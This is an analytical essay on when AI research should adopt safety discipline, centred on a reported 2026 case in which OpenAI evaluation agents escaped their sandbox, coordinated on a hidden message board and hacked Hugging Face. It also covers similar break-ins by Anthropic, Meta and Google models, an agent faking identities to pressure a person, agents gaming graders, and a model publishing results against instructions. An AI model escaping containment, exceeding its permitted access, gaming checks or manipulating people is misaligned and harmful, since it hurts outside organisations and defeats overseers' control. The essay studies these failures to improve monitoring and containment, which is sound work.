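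Delay has drawbacks, including for users who would benefit from a better model. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) note that traditional hazard analysis takes a lot of time and depends on scarce experts, and that software teams rarely adopt it for machine-learning products. They propose that language models do part of the work, with people overseeing the critical steps. That might make the analysis practical, but their article is a position paper, and a model might overlook the same hazards in its successor that it would overlook in itself.

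British safety regulation requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. In the example of 1,000 updates, holding each doubted update for three days would delay updates by nine hours on average and give the company a chance to catch 30 of the 50 faulty ones. That delay might be too long for a small change to a harmless product, but it seems justified for a model with hundreds of millions of users, provided the extra test can find the fault.

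A large developer could test whether hazard records work by randomly assigning some hazards a full record and others the usual summary, then comparing how often the receiving team acts without prompting. A separate safety group would watch all the hazards and step in if a serious one was being ignored. If full records raised the share of hazards acted on without prompting from 50% to 70%, a test with about 190 hazards in total would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

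## Hazards inside research: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hazard records and release gates protect people when a model changes hands or goes on sale. In 2026 OpenAI trained a research model that it never intended to release, and only a few of its staff used it. That July, during tests of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, agents running mainly on this model left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a running copy of a model that works on a task by itself and can use a computer.)

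The research model had almost none of the features that companies and lawmakers treat as signs of deployment. The public couldn't use it, nobody paid for it, few people inside the company had access, and OpenAI had tried to isolate it from outside systems. A company that waits for release before applying operational safety discipline would never have applied it to this model. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) says that European rules may not cover the model either.

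GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, also took part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 5% of the agents ran on Sol and the rest on the research model. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that customers get with Sol, so in this respect the model was more dangerous in the laboratory than as a product. Release adds other dangers because it gives criminals a chance to misuse a model, but serious harm can occur well before release.

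### Warnings from late May to July

OpenAI set out the sequence of events in a technical report on August 26.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cyberattack evaluation, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop. |
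| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline. |
| July 7 | The evaluations resumed. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the breach. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. |
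| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and then to connect the breach with its own models. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its involvement. |

Some OpenAI staff already had information that might have prevented the breach. One team had seen the message board in May, and the staff who responded on June 27 had also found it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the board or what the messages meant. They dealt with the problem they could see, a security flaw in one piece of software. Staff blocked the flaw, removed the exposed credentials, told the software's maker and restarted the tests. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet.

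The way OpenAI classified the problem probably contributed to this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and only later as a result of misalignment in the models. A security engineer would naturally ask how an agent got out, but asking why it tried is more natural for an alignment researcher. OpenAI restarted the tests after July 5 with an answer only to the first question.

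Missing information is a weaker explanation for the decision on June 27, since the responders had traced the activity themselves. The evaluation was supposed to make agents attack software, so once the responders knew where the suspicious traffic came from, it may have looked like part of the exercise. Familiarity may also have mattered. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had been happening for a while and that staff always tried to patch the gaps. People who have already patched several escapes may see the next one as just another gap to patch. Both explanations are guesses, because OpenAI has not published the reasoning of anyone involved. Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes this omission in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

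A company that runs tens of thousands of agents will see odd behavior all the time, so it is easy to judge the staff unfairly in hindsight. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says "should have". The difficulty of recognizing such signals at the time is a reasonable defense of how staff acted in May, but a poor one for resuming the tests two days after July 5, when responders had confirmed that agents controlled part of the company's own infrastructure.

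OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to find out when it did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face knew AI agents had attacked it but not which model they used. The alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which had not contributed to the breach. Hugging Face had found traces of an OpenAI server in its investigation, so it might have identified the source anyway, but probably later.

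### Why the usual safeguards were missing

OpenAI ran the evaluations without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewers that protect its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI also tested the automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

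Even a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. If the reduction had applied evenly, about seven would have remained. They would have had far fewer others to work with, but OpenAI could not have counted on all of them failing.

The reason for switching off classifiers doesn't apply to monitoring. A classifier changes the test score when it blocks an action, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person affects the score only if that person stops the run. OpenAI could therefore have monitored the evaluations closely and still measured what it wanted to measure. Instructions to stay within bounds are an intermediate case, since they might lower the score by making a model less inventive.

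Before July, OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning, or chain of thought, of models in many of its most advanced training runs, as well as most of its internal coding agents. But the employee who spoke to Booth said that evaluations ran on a separate system, which the company did not monitor by default. The monitoring therefore covered everyday use of the models but missed evaluations in which the company deliberately encouraged them to carry out attacks.

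OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But by then OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior. If the deployed system included those improvements, testing it on the same incident would overstate how well it would perform on a new one. An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the June 27 alert had reached staff two weeks before the breach.

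With no close monitoring, OpenAI depended heavily on the isolation of the test environment. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI kept this connection because some of its tests needed extra software. That convenience is reasonable in ordinary research but harder to justify in a test of hacking ability.

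### Tasks that no model had solved

The evaluation, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. For 198 of them, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47).

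Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That would be at least 269 tasks, about 70 more than OpenAI's models had failed to solve. The estimate may be too high, but OpenAI's scoring checked only the answer, not how the model had obtained it, so the models may have solved some tasks by an unintended route.

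OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents rarely gave up on a task. The longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something outside their permitted limits. This is a predictable result of rewarding success without rewarding a decision to stop. Suppose a model faces a task it can't solve without cheating, and it gets one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including giving up. If cheating works 2% of the time, it earns 0.02 points on average, so training will favor cheating even though it nearly always fails.

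If the grader also gave half a point for correctly reporting that a task is broken, cheating would have the higher expected score only if it worked more than half the time. OpenAI says it is making wider use of graders that reward models for stopping to report a broken task. However, the broken tasks must first be identified, or a model could earn points by calling every difficult task impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks show how hard it can be to tell which tasks are broken.

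Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed the test. They continued because they wrongly expected the scorer to check their methods as well, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Some refused to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in.

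Training had reinforced some of these habits. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that models had sometimes earned rewards after they used tools or systems they were not supposed to use. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this behavior became more common as training went on. OpenAI had also accidentally created impossible training tasks, such as asking an agent without internet access to use files stored online.

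An experiment at Anthropic provides more direct evidence that flawed training can cause such behavior. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 sets of practice tasks in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much. Bad tasks were far more concentrated in the experiment than in ordinary training, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how much of it occurred at OpenAI.

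### How OpenAI responded

Even during an emergency, OpenAI did not fully know which versions it was running. By July 23, it believed it had shut down all work on the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still running.

The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. By November it was monitoring every internal use that involved tools and had concluded that isolation alone could not contain its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

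Under the most specific new rule, severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On June 27 staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed grounds to continue. The rule reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced before *Challenger*, when they had to show that a launch was unsafe.

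The rule might still have failed on June 27, since it applies only to the most severe alerts and OpenAI might not have classified that alert as one of them. The term "false positive" is also ambiguous in a hacking test, because responders can confirm that suspicious activity is real and still decide that it is part of the exercise. A better standard would be whether the agent stayed within the limits of its task, which would have made June 27 a clear case for stopping.

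OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. The 30-minute target seems fast enough for an attack like July's, in which the agents took just under 13 hours to go from controlling one part of a Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. More capable models may move faster, and OpenAI is building a system to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

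False alarms will make the rule harder to maintain. If monitors raised 20 false alarms on a project in a month and each stopped work for two hours, the project would lose 40 hours, or almost 6% of the month. Researchers would have good reason to ask for a higher threshold. OpenAI will have to record how many alerts were justified if it wants to answer them with evidence beyond the July incident.

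OpenAI also promised to clarify decision rights, including who can stop a run, who must tell affected outsiders and who can approve a restart. The right to approve a restart may matter most, since the tests resumed on July 7 before the company understood the agents' behavior. A person named to approve restarts would have a reason to ask other teams what they had seen. In August, OpenAI said it was still developing the protocol that would include these rights, and it did not say publicly who would hold them.

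### Limits on the outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine the agents' behavior. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI did not pay for the work but gave the investigators free model use that they valued at about $400,000.

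Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13 and could remove any nonpublic information from their account. The investigators and OpenAI agreed to leave out the training period, the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. The investigators therefore did not examine the warning in May or assess the company's response to the alerts of June 27 and July 5.

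A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that nobody should call such an investigation independent, since OpenAI could edit it and refuse future access. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, also found the limits alarming. The investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their wording. They stood by their conclusions and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions.

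The right to redact is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, and the investigators' findings are damaging enough to OpenAI that heavy censorship seems unlikely. Their account of what the agents did is probably reliable in its main points. Another weakness is that the investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze most of it. They saw no sign that Sol's analysis was deceptive but could not rule it out.

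Their work is much less of a check on OpenAI as an organization. METR had itself proposed a more demanding standard in July, under which investigators could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take months, but without one, almost everything known about who saw the warnings and what they did about them comes from OpenAI.

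### Similar incidents at other organizations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

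The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had normally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests ended. A random 1% sample would have missed all six runs about 94% of the time (0.99^6 ≈ 0.94). Spot checks like this can show that a common problem is under control, but they will usually miss a rare one.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a follow-up a month later, it blamed both, saying that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

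In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access (Fortune, 2026; CTV News, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Mistakes in test environments run by the same contractor had therefore affected two competing developers. Outside testers can bring a fresh view of a model, but when several developers use the same tester, its errors may affect all of them.

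The same week, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own tests. An agent created false online identities to pressure a real person into approving harmful code, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Anthropic identified the model as Claude Mythos 5. In this case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

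Google knew by July of three intrusions by its Gemini models but did not disclose them until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September, as Willison (2026) recounts. Google explained that the models had caused no harm and had stopped once they determined they were in a real company's systems. The models behaved better than some of the others did, but other developers could still have used the information in July, when they were deciding whether to check their own tests.

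Companies mostly decide whether to tell the public about such cases, so the number of known incidents is a minimum. According to Booth, California's and New York's laws require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's law is not yet in force.

### Separating the organization from the model

Model behavior explains why agents tried to leave the test environment and why hundreds of them joined an attack that many recognized as wrong, but the agents could keep trying for weeks after staff first saw them do it because of how the company was organized. The breach probably would not have happened if either the agents had stayed within the limits of their task or the company had stopped the tests on July 5.

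OpenAI's later test is the best evidence that the setting, which the organization chose, mattered. Changing the system prompt and surrounding software was enough to cut attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. The Anthropic cases are better evidence for differences between models. All three models had internet access that Anthropic had told them they lacked. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued, while a newer research model broke in but stopped once it reached the same conclusion. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

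The explanations overlap because OpenAI's decisions helped shape the model. Agents running on the research model had trained during the weeks when the message board and unauthorized internet access were available. If OpenAI had stopped that training and repaired it after the team's observation in May, the agents in July might have been both less able and less inclined to attack anyone. A missed warning during research can therefore leave a weakness in place that the model learns to use.

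Product deadlines explain less about this incident than they do about the flattering version of GPT-4o. The main model had no customers or launch date, and the British government's testers had no product to sell. OpenAI moved its safety teams under a research executive in July, too late to affect the decisions in May and June. Competition to build more capable models may have encouraged OpenAI to restart its tests quickly, but the company has not published the records that would show this.

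Those records would also show whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone, and what the on-call staff considered on June 27. State governments may obtain the records. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

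## Where exploratory norms should give way to safety discipline

The Hugging Face breach is a reason to begin operational safety discipline before release. The general argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Research can tolerate errors that are cheap, contained and informative.
2. It can't tolerate errors whose effects may escape the experiment or prove impossible to undo.
3. Whether effects can escape or last depends on what a model can do, what it has access to and which safeguards surround it, whatever the company calls the work.

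If the premises are true, safety discipline should begin as soon as an experiment's effects could spread beyond the experiment or become permanent. That may happen long before release, and before any legal duty triggered by public access or sale applies.

### Errors that research can afford

The failed training run on the smallest *K2-Horizon* model was cheap, hurt nobody outside the project and taught the team something. Research depends on failures like this, and a team that had to justify each experiment in advance would try fewer ideas.

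A team should accept an error only if someone learns from it and it does little harm, including to people outside the project. If nobody reads the record of a failed run, the company has taken a risk and learned nothing from it. If an error harms an outsider, the researchers can't call it minor just because it did little damage to their own project.

*Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, suggests why research can usually tolerate mistakes. It sorts systems by two properties, complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts can interact in ways nobody planned. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next because there is little slack and no time to delay a step or find a substitute. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent teacher or retract a bad decision, and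 it even values unexpected interactions.

An experiment with Heron on an isolated computer has the same slack as a university. If the model does something odd on Friday, the researchers can look into it on Monday. But if they connect hundreds of copies to one another and to the internet, the copies can share a discovery and act on it before anyone reads the first log. This would still be research, but it would be closer to the nuclear plant on Perrow's chart.

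A small incident at OpenAI shows how hard some effects are to undo. When the company's long-running model posted its results on a public code site against instructions, staff quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The post contained a useful training technique, so the leak seems to have done little harm. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a customer's private data.

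The incident also supports the third premise. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of the sandbox, but this one kept trying for an hour until it found a weakness. Its greater persistence extended the experiment's reach, meaning how far its effects could travel and whether anyone could reverse them. Access and safeguards also change reach. For example, Heron's habit of guessing passwords is harmless on an imitation login page but dangerous on a real one.

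A team also has to judge reach across all its runs together. About one in 23,500 of Anthropic's cybersecurity test runs was involved in a break-in, so any single run looks safe, but a developer that carried out 100,000 such runs would expect about four cases.

### High-reliability theory and its critics

The second premise conflicts with a common view of how organizations learn. According to a recollection quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*, scholars once took learning by trial and error for granted, so they were intrigued by groups in which "the first error was the last trial". In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began to study such groups. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1988 that trial and error was the best way to manage risk. The Berkeley researchers disagreed, because in the industries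 they studied a single error could end the whole industry.

Their work became known as high-reliability theory, which holds that organizations with the right habits can run hazardous technology with very few accidents. La Porte and Paula Consolini described some of these habits in air traffic control and on aircraft carriers in 1991, and Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later helped reduce them to five. People in such organizations look for small failures, resist simple explanations of them, pay close attention to the work as it happens, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank.

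The blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that an inspector could judge an organization on these habits before anything serious goes wrong. At an AI developer, an inspector might pick ten odd events from last month's logs and ask who followed them up. The post adds that Weick and Sutcliffe leave out some factors that other writers consider very important, so a good result would be only partly reassuring.

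These organizations use emergency rules only some of the time. The recollection in *Organizing for Reliability* describes different lines of authority for normal periods, busy periods and emergencies. A research group could likewise keep exploratory norms for most of its work and use stricter rules only while a particular experiment is running.

Perrow doubted that good habits were enough. He developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to the theory, complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have accidents even if everyone tries hard to prevent them. Four failures combined there, three of which had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any one alone. The operators received correct but misleading readings and made matters worse by following their training. Perrow concluded that society should abandon,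 shrink or redesign the systems that could kill the most people.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which used formerly classified archives to uncover a series of close calls. By Perrow's account, the organizations involved often failed to learn from accidents because their own interests got in the way, and Sagan found high-reliability theory the weaker explanation.

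However, close calls are ambiguous evidence. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that a reader can take Sagan's cases as proof of either luck or strong defenses, since no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. Perrow's chemical-plant figures suggest that luck can last a long time. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. None was that deadly, because other conditions for a catastrophe were missing each time.

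Leveson and colleagues think both theories are flawed. They object that Perrow classified whole industries when the danger depends on how engineers design a particular system. Air traffic control, for example, is safe partly because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart. They also object that high-reliability researchers chose organizations with good safety records and assumed that the habits they saw were the cause.

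Those organizations also had advantages that AI developers lack. La Porte and Consolini wrote that staff at these organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in about 75 years. A developer that replaces its best model every few months, and can't fully explain how its models work, shouldn't expect the same habits to produce the same safety record.

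The dispute is about whether discipline is enough. Neither side recommends relaxed rules for a system that might not survive its first serious error, so the second premise still holds. But AI developers work in much less stable conditions than an aircraft carrier's crew, so they should rely less on alert staff and more on limiting what an experiment can reach. Leveson and colleagues say that removing a hazard is usually cheaper and more effective than guarding against it. For example, a developer can remove an internet connection that a test doesn't need.

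Adding safeguards is less dependable when a single cause can disable several of them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, describes stacking protections so that all of them would have to fail before an incident could occur. If three safeguards each independently fail 10% of the time, all three will fail together once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A 2% chance that a single cause disables all three raises the combined failure rate to about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. The July evaluations had such a cause, because OpenAI switched off several protections at once to measure the models' full ability.

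Backups can also make people bolder. Each joint in the *Challenger* booster rockets had a second O-ring. According to Leveson and colleagues, this helped convince managers that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first O-ring failed. Both O-rings failed during the launch.

### Three rules compared

A company could start applying operational discipline when it releases a model, when the model crosses a capability threshold, or when the effects of the work could reach outsiders or become permanent. These three rules lead to different decisions in four ordinary cases.

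| Case | Release rule | Capability threshold | Reach of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy experiment on a small, isolated model | Exploratory norms | Exploratory norms | Exploratory norms |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation of an unreleased model | Exploratory norms | Discipline, if the company already knows the model is over the threshold | Discipline, unless staff have shown that containment would hold |
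| Internal coding agent | Exploratory norms | Depends on the model | Discipline for actions that affect live systems |
| Public preview | Discipline, unless a "preview" label exempts it | Depends on the model | Discipline |

None of the three rules applies to the toy experiment, and none should. A student who trains a tiny model to lie about the color of a square shouldn't have to consult a committee. If the student then connected the model to a real email account, only the reach rule would apply.

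A threshold is hard to apply to dangerous-capability evaluations, because the company runs them to find out whether the model has crossed it. Staff would be working under exploratory norms when they knew least about the model. A company can avoid this by assuming that a new model is over the threshold until tests show otherwise. That would be sensible for the successor to a model that came close to the threshold, but excessive for a much smaller model.

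Under a release rule, an internal coding agent such as Heron might never come under safety discipline. The reach rule applies discipline according to what the agent is doing. Engineers can throw away a bad draft when Heron writes code in a separate copy of a program, but they may not be able to recover if it deletes records from a live database or sends a password to an outside service. The company can therefore let Heron experiment freely in the copy and require monitoring and approval for everything else.

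The capability threshold works worst for the public preview. Most company frameworks don't count flattery as a dangerous capability, and by their standard the GPT-4o of April 2025 was not especially dangerous. But it had hundreds of millions of users, some of them in distress, and OpenAI couldn't undo advice that a person had already acted on. Rules based on release or reach would both have required safety discipline.

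The reach rule follows most directly from the three premises, but it has a serious practical weakness because someone has to judge what an experiment can reach and may get it wrong. Anthropic, for example, had told its models that they had no internet access when they did. A researcher who is eager to start also has a motive to believe that the sandbox will contain the experiment.

A capability threshold can compensate for this. Above the threshold, the company would assume that a model's effects can escape containment until someone outside the project has tried and failed to break it. OpenAI's policy since July already combines capability and access criteria, requiring monitoring when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

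Release is still useful as the latest acceptable date for safety discipline to begin, because outsiders can observe it. A law that depended only on reach would be hard to enforce without inspectors inside the company.

The reach rule would change less than they might fear for the dozen researchers using Heron to look for better training methods. They could still choose their own hypotheses, abandon a plan halfway through and fail repeatedly. Once they gave Heron internet access, they would have to record the exact configuration, monitor the runs, report certain events and name someone who could stop the work. They could drop most of these requirements after disconnecting it.

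### Tests that need the safeguards off

Evaluators sometimes have to remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Operational discipline that required keeping every production safeguard on would prevent some of the most important safety research.

Evaluators need to remove only the protections that would distort a test's result. They can compensate with protections that don't, such as monitoring. They can also run a hacking test against simulated companies on a network with no outside connection, loading any extra software in advance. A model with fewer safeguards needs stronger containment, so this research calls for more discipline than ordinary product work.

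Some tests need real-world conditions. For example, a simulated internet may not be convincing enough to show whether a model can deceive a stranger online. Evaluators who run that test on the real internet are conducting an operation that affects people who never agreed to take part, and they should plan it as one. Sometimes they should instead accept a less realistic test and a less certain answer.

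### Slower research and useful rule-breaking

Safety discipline takes time, which delays some of the work that would make models safer. Less obviously, it can also discourage people from breaking rules when doing so would improve safety. Even high-reliability theorists admired front-line workers who got around foolish rules to keep a system safe. A researcher who ignores the approved test plan because something looks strange may find a hazard that the plan would have missed.

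The time spent on safety reviews depends mainly on how many experiments the rules cover. If a hypothetical laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year and each review takes two days, reviewing them all would take 2,000 working days. If only 50 of the experiments could affect outsiders, reviewing those would take 100 days, so exempting toy experiments would save most of the time. If a company applied heavy rules to everything, its researchers would soon regard all of the rules as a nuisance.

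Rule-breaking is harder to deal with. Leveson and colleagues reply to the high-reliability theorists that workers who ignore procedures sometimes prevent accidents and frequently cause them, and that it usually becomes clear only afterward whether breaking the rule helped. A company can still let anyone depart from the plan to run an extra test inside the containment, question a result or stop the work, while forbidding anyone to weaken the containment on their own.

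Even then, some researchers will drop good ideas because the paperwork is tedious, and nobody will know which ideas were lost. Leveson and colleagues observe that the safest chemical plant is the one that nobody builds. But an unbuilt plant produces no chemicals. Safety limits how a laboratory may do its work, but it can't be the laboratory's only purpose. Unnecessary rules should therefore be removed regularly, preferably by people who have to follow them.

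### Learning from real use

OpenAI has long argued that developers learn what is dangerous by releasing models gradually and watching what happens, a policy it calls iterative deployment. The company began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that this had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Misuse often took different forms from the ones its staff had feared most.

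OpenAI gives a more general reason in its 2025 post. It now expects AI progress to be continuous, so that developers learn from each model how to make the next one safe. On this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and society also gets time to adapt. If progress instead came in one sudden jump, developers would have to treat every model with extreme caution, as practice for the decisive one. OpenAI once took that approach with GPT-2, which it at first withheld from the public.

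Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that OpenAI's post subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a fair warning about how a company could use the argument. The post is more mixed, because OpenAI also says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize. OpenAI accepts that it may need to test some future models in secure settings, release them only to trusted users, or release only the tools they help to build.

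OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is strong evidence for learning from use, because internal use exposed failures that existing tests had missed. When staff later replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior and missed only minor cases.

But that episode also supports discipline before release. OpenAI could learn from the failures because it had limited the model to a few users, monitored them and kept the ability to pause. Those measures contained most of the errors and limited the harm they did. The exception was the leak to the public code site, the only effect that staff couldn't reverse.

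A small release can give a company most of the information about a fault that a full release would, with a tiny fraction of the harm, provided that someone notices the fault when it appears. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000. If 3,000 people each have ten conversations, there is a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once, and on average about three people will encounter it. If the company goes straight to 100 million users who each have ten conversations, the fault will appear about 100,000 times.

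Small releases are worse at finding harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, or that require a determined criminal. They also don't help when the first step is irreversible. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall them, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Iterative deployment is therefore a good policy only for errors that the company can correct.

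### What the Space Shuttle's label did

Another worry is that strict operating rules will make people think a system is finished. The best-known example is NASA's Space Shuttle, which President Ronald Reagan declared "fully operational" in July 1982, after only four flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident* (2003) gives two non-engineering reasons for the timing. NASA wanted approval for a space station, which would not move forward while the shuttle was still in development, and it was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for satellite launches.

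The shuttle was still in its early flight tests, although NASA called it operational. NASA had expected to prepare a shuttle for its next flight in 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. But each safe return seemed to confirm the label, and managers increasingly accepted parts that performed below specification because earlier flights had survived the same defects.

NASA completed 24 shuttle flights before it lost *Challenger* on the 25th, but that record was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The board put the failure rate of launch vehicles at between 2% and 5%. A vehicle with a 4% chance of failure per flight would complete 24 flights without a loss about 38% of the time (0.96^24 ≈ 0.38).

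The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how NASA engineers expected many anomalies on every mission because the shuttle was experimental, so a single one didn't alarm them. When foam fell off and did no serious damage, they treated this as evidence that the design could tolerate falling foam. Simply continuing to think of the shuttle as an experiment may therefore not have been enough to keep it safe. Managers, meanwhile, planned launches as if they were running a regular service. Before *Columbia* was lost, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline, as Leveson and colleagues recount.

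NASA tolerated surprises like a research laboratory while trying to keep to a schedule like an airline's. AI developers could easily do the same. Their staff see models behave strangely every day and learn not to worry about most of it, while product managers promise customers a new version every few weeks.

Changing how NASA described the shuttle did not help much. After *Challenger*, Richard Truly, who ran NASA's space flight program, said the agency would always have to treat the shuttle like "an R&D test program". NASA stopped describing it as operational in the way an airliner is, but still assumed it could launch the shuttle on or near any date it chose.

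In *A Look Ahead* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked NASA for both more curiosity and more discipline. It wanted engineers to look relentlessly for the next piece of falling foam. It also wanted people not responsible for schedule or budget to control technical standards, as in high-reliability organizations. For an AI developer, this would mean stricter rules on what a model can access, while researchers keep investigating it as something they don't yet understand. An unexplained result should remain under investigation after launch, even if it has done no harm so far.

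The board also recommended recertifying the shuttle, from its materials to the whole vehicle, before NASA flew it beyond 2010. Similarly, a hazard record sets conditions for reopening a question about a single fault. A developer could also let its approval of a whole model expire when people begin using the model in ways its tests did not cover.

### Deciding when to pause

Rules about monitoring and reporting achieve little unless someone can stop the work. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this is safe because the sailor can only call a landing off, the aircraft can nearly always fly around and try again, and the sailor doesn't need to know what the rest of the fleet is doing.

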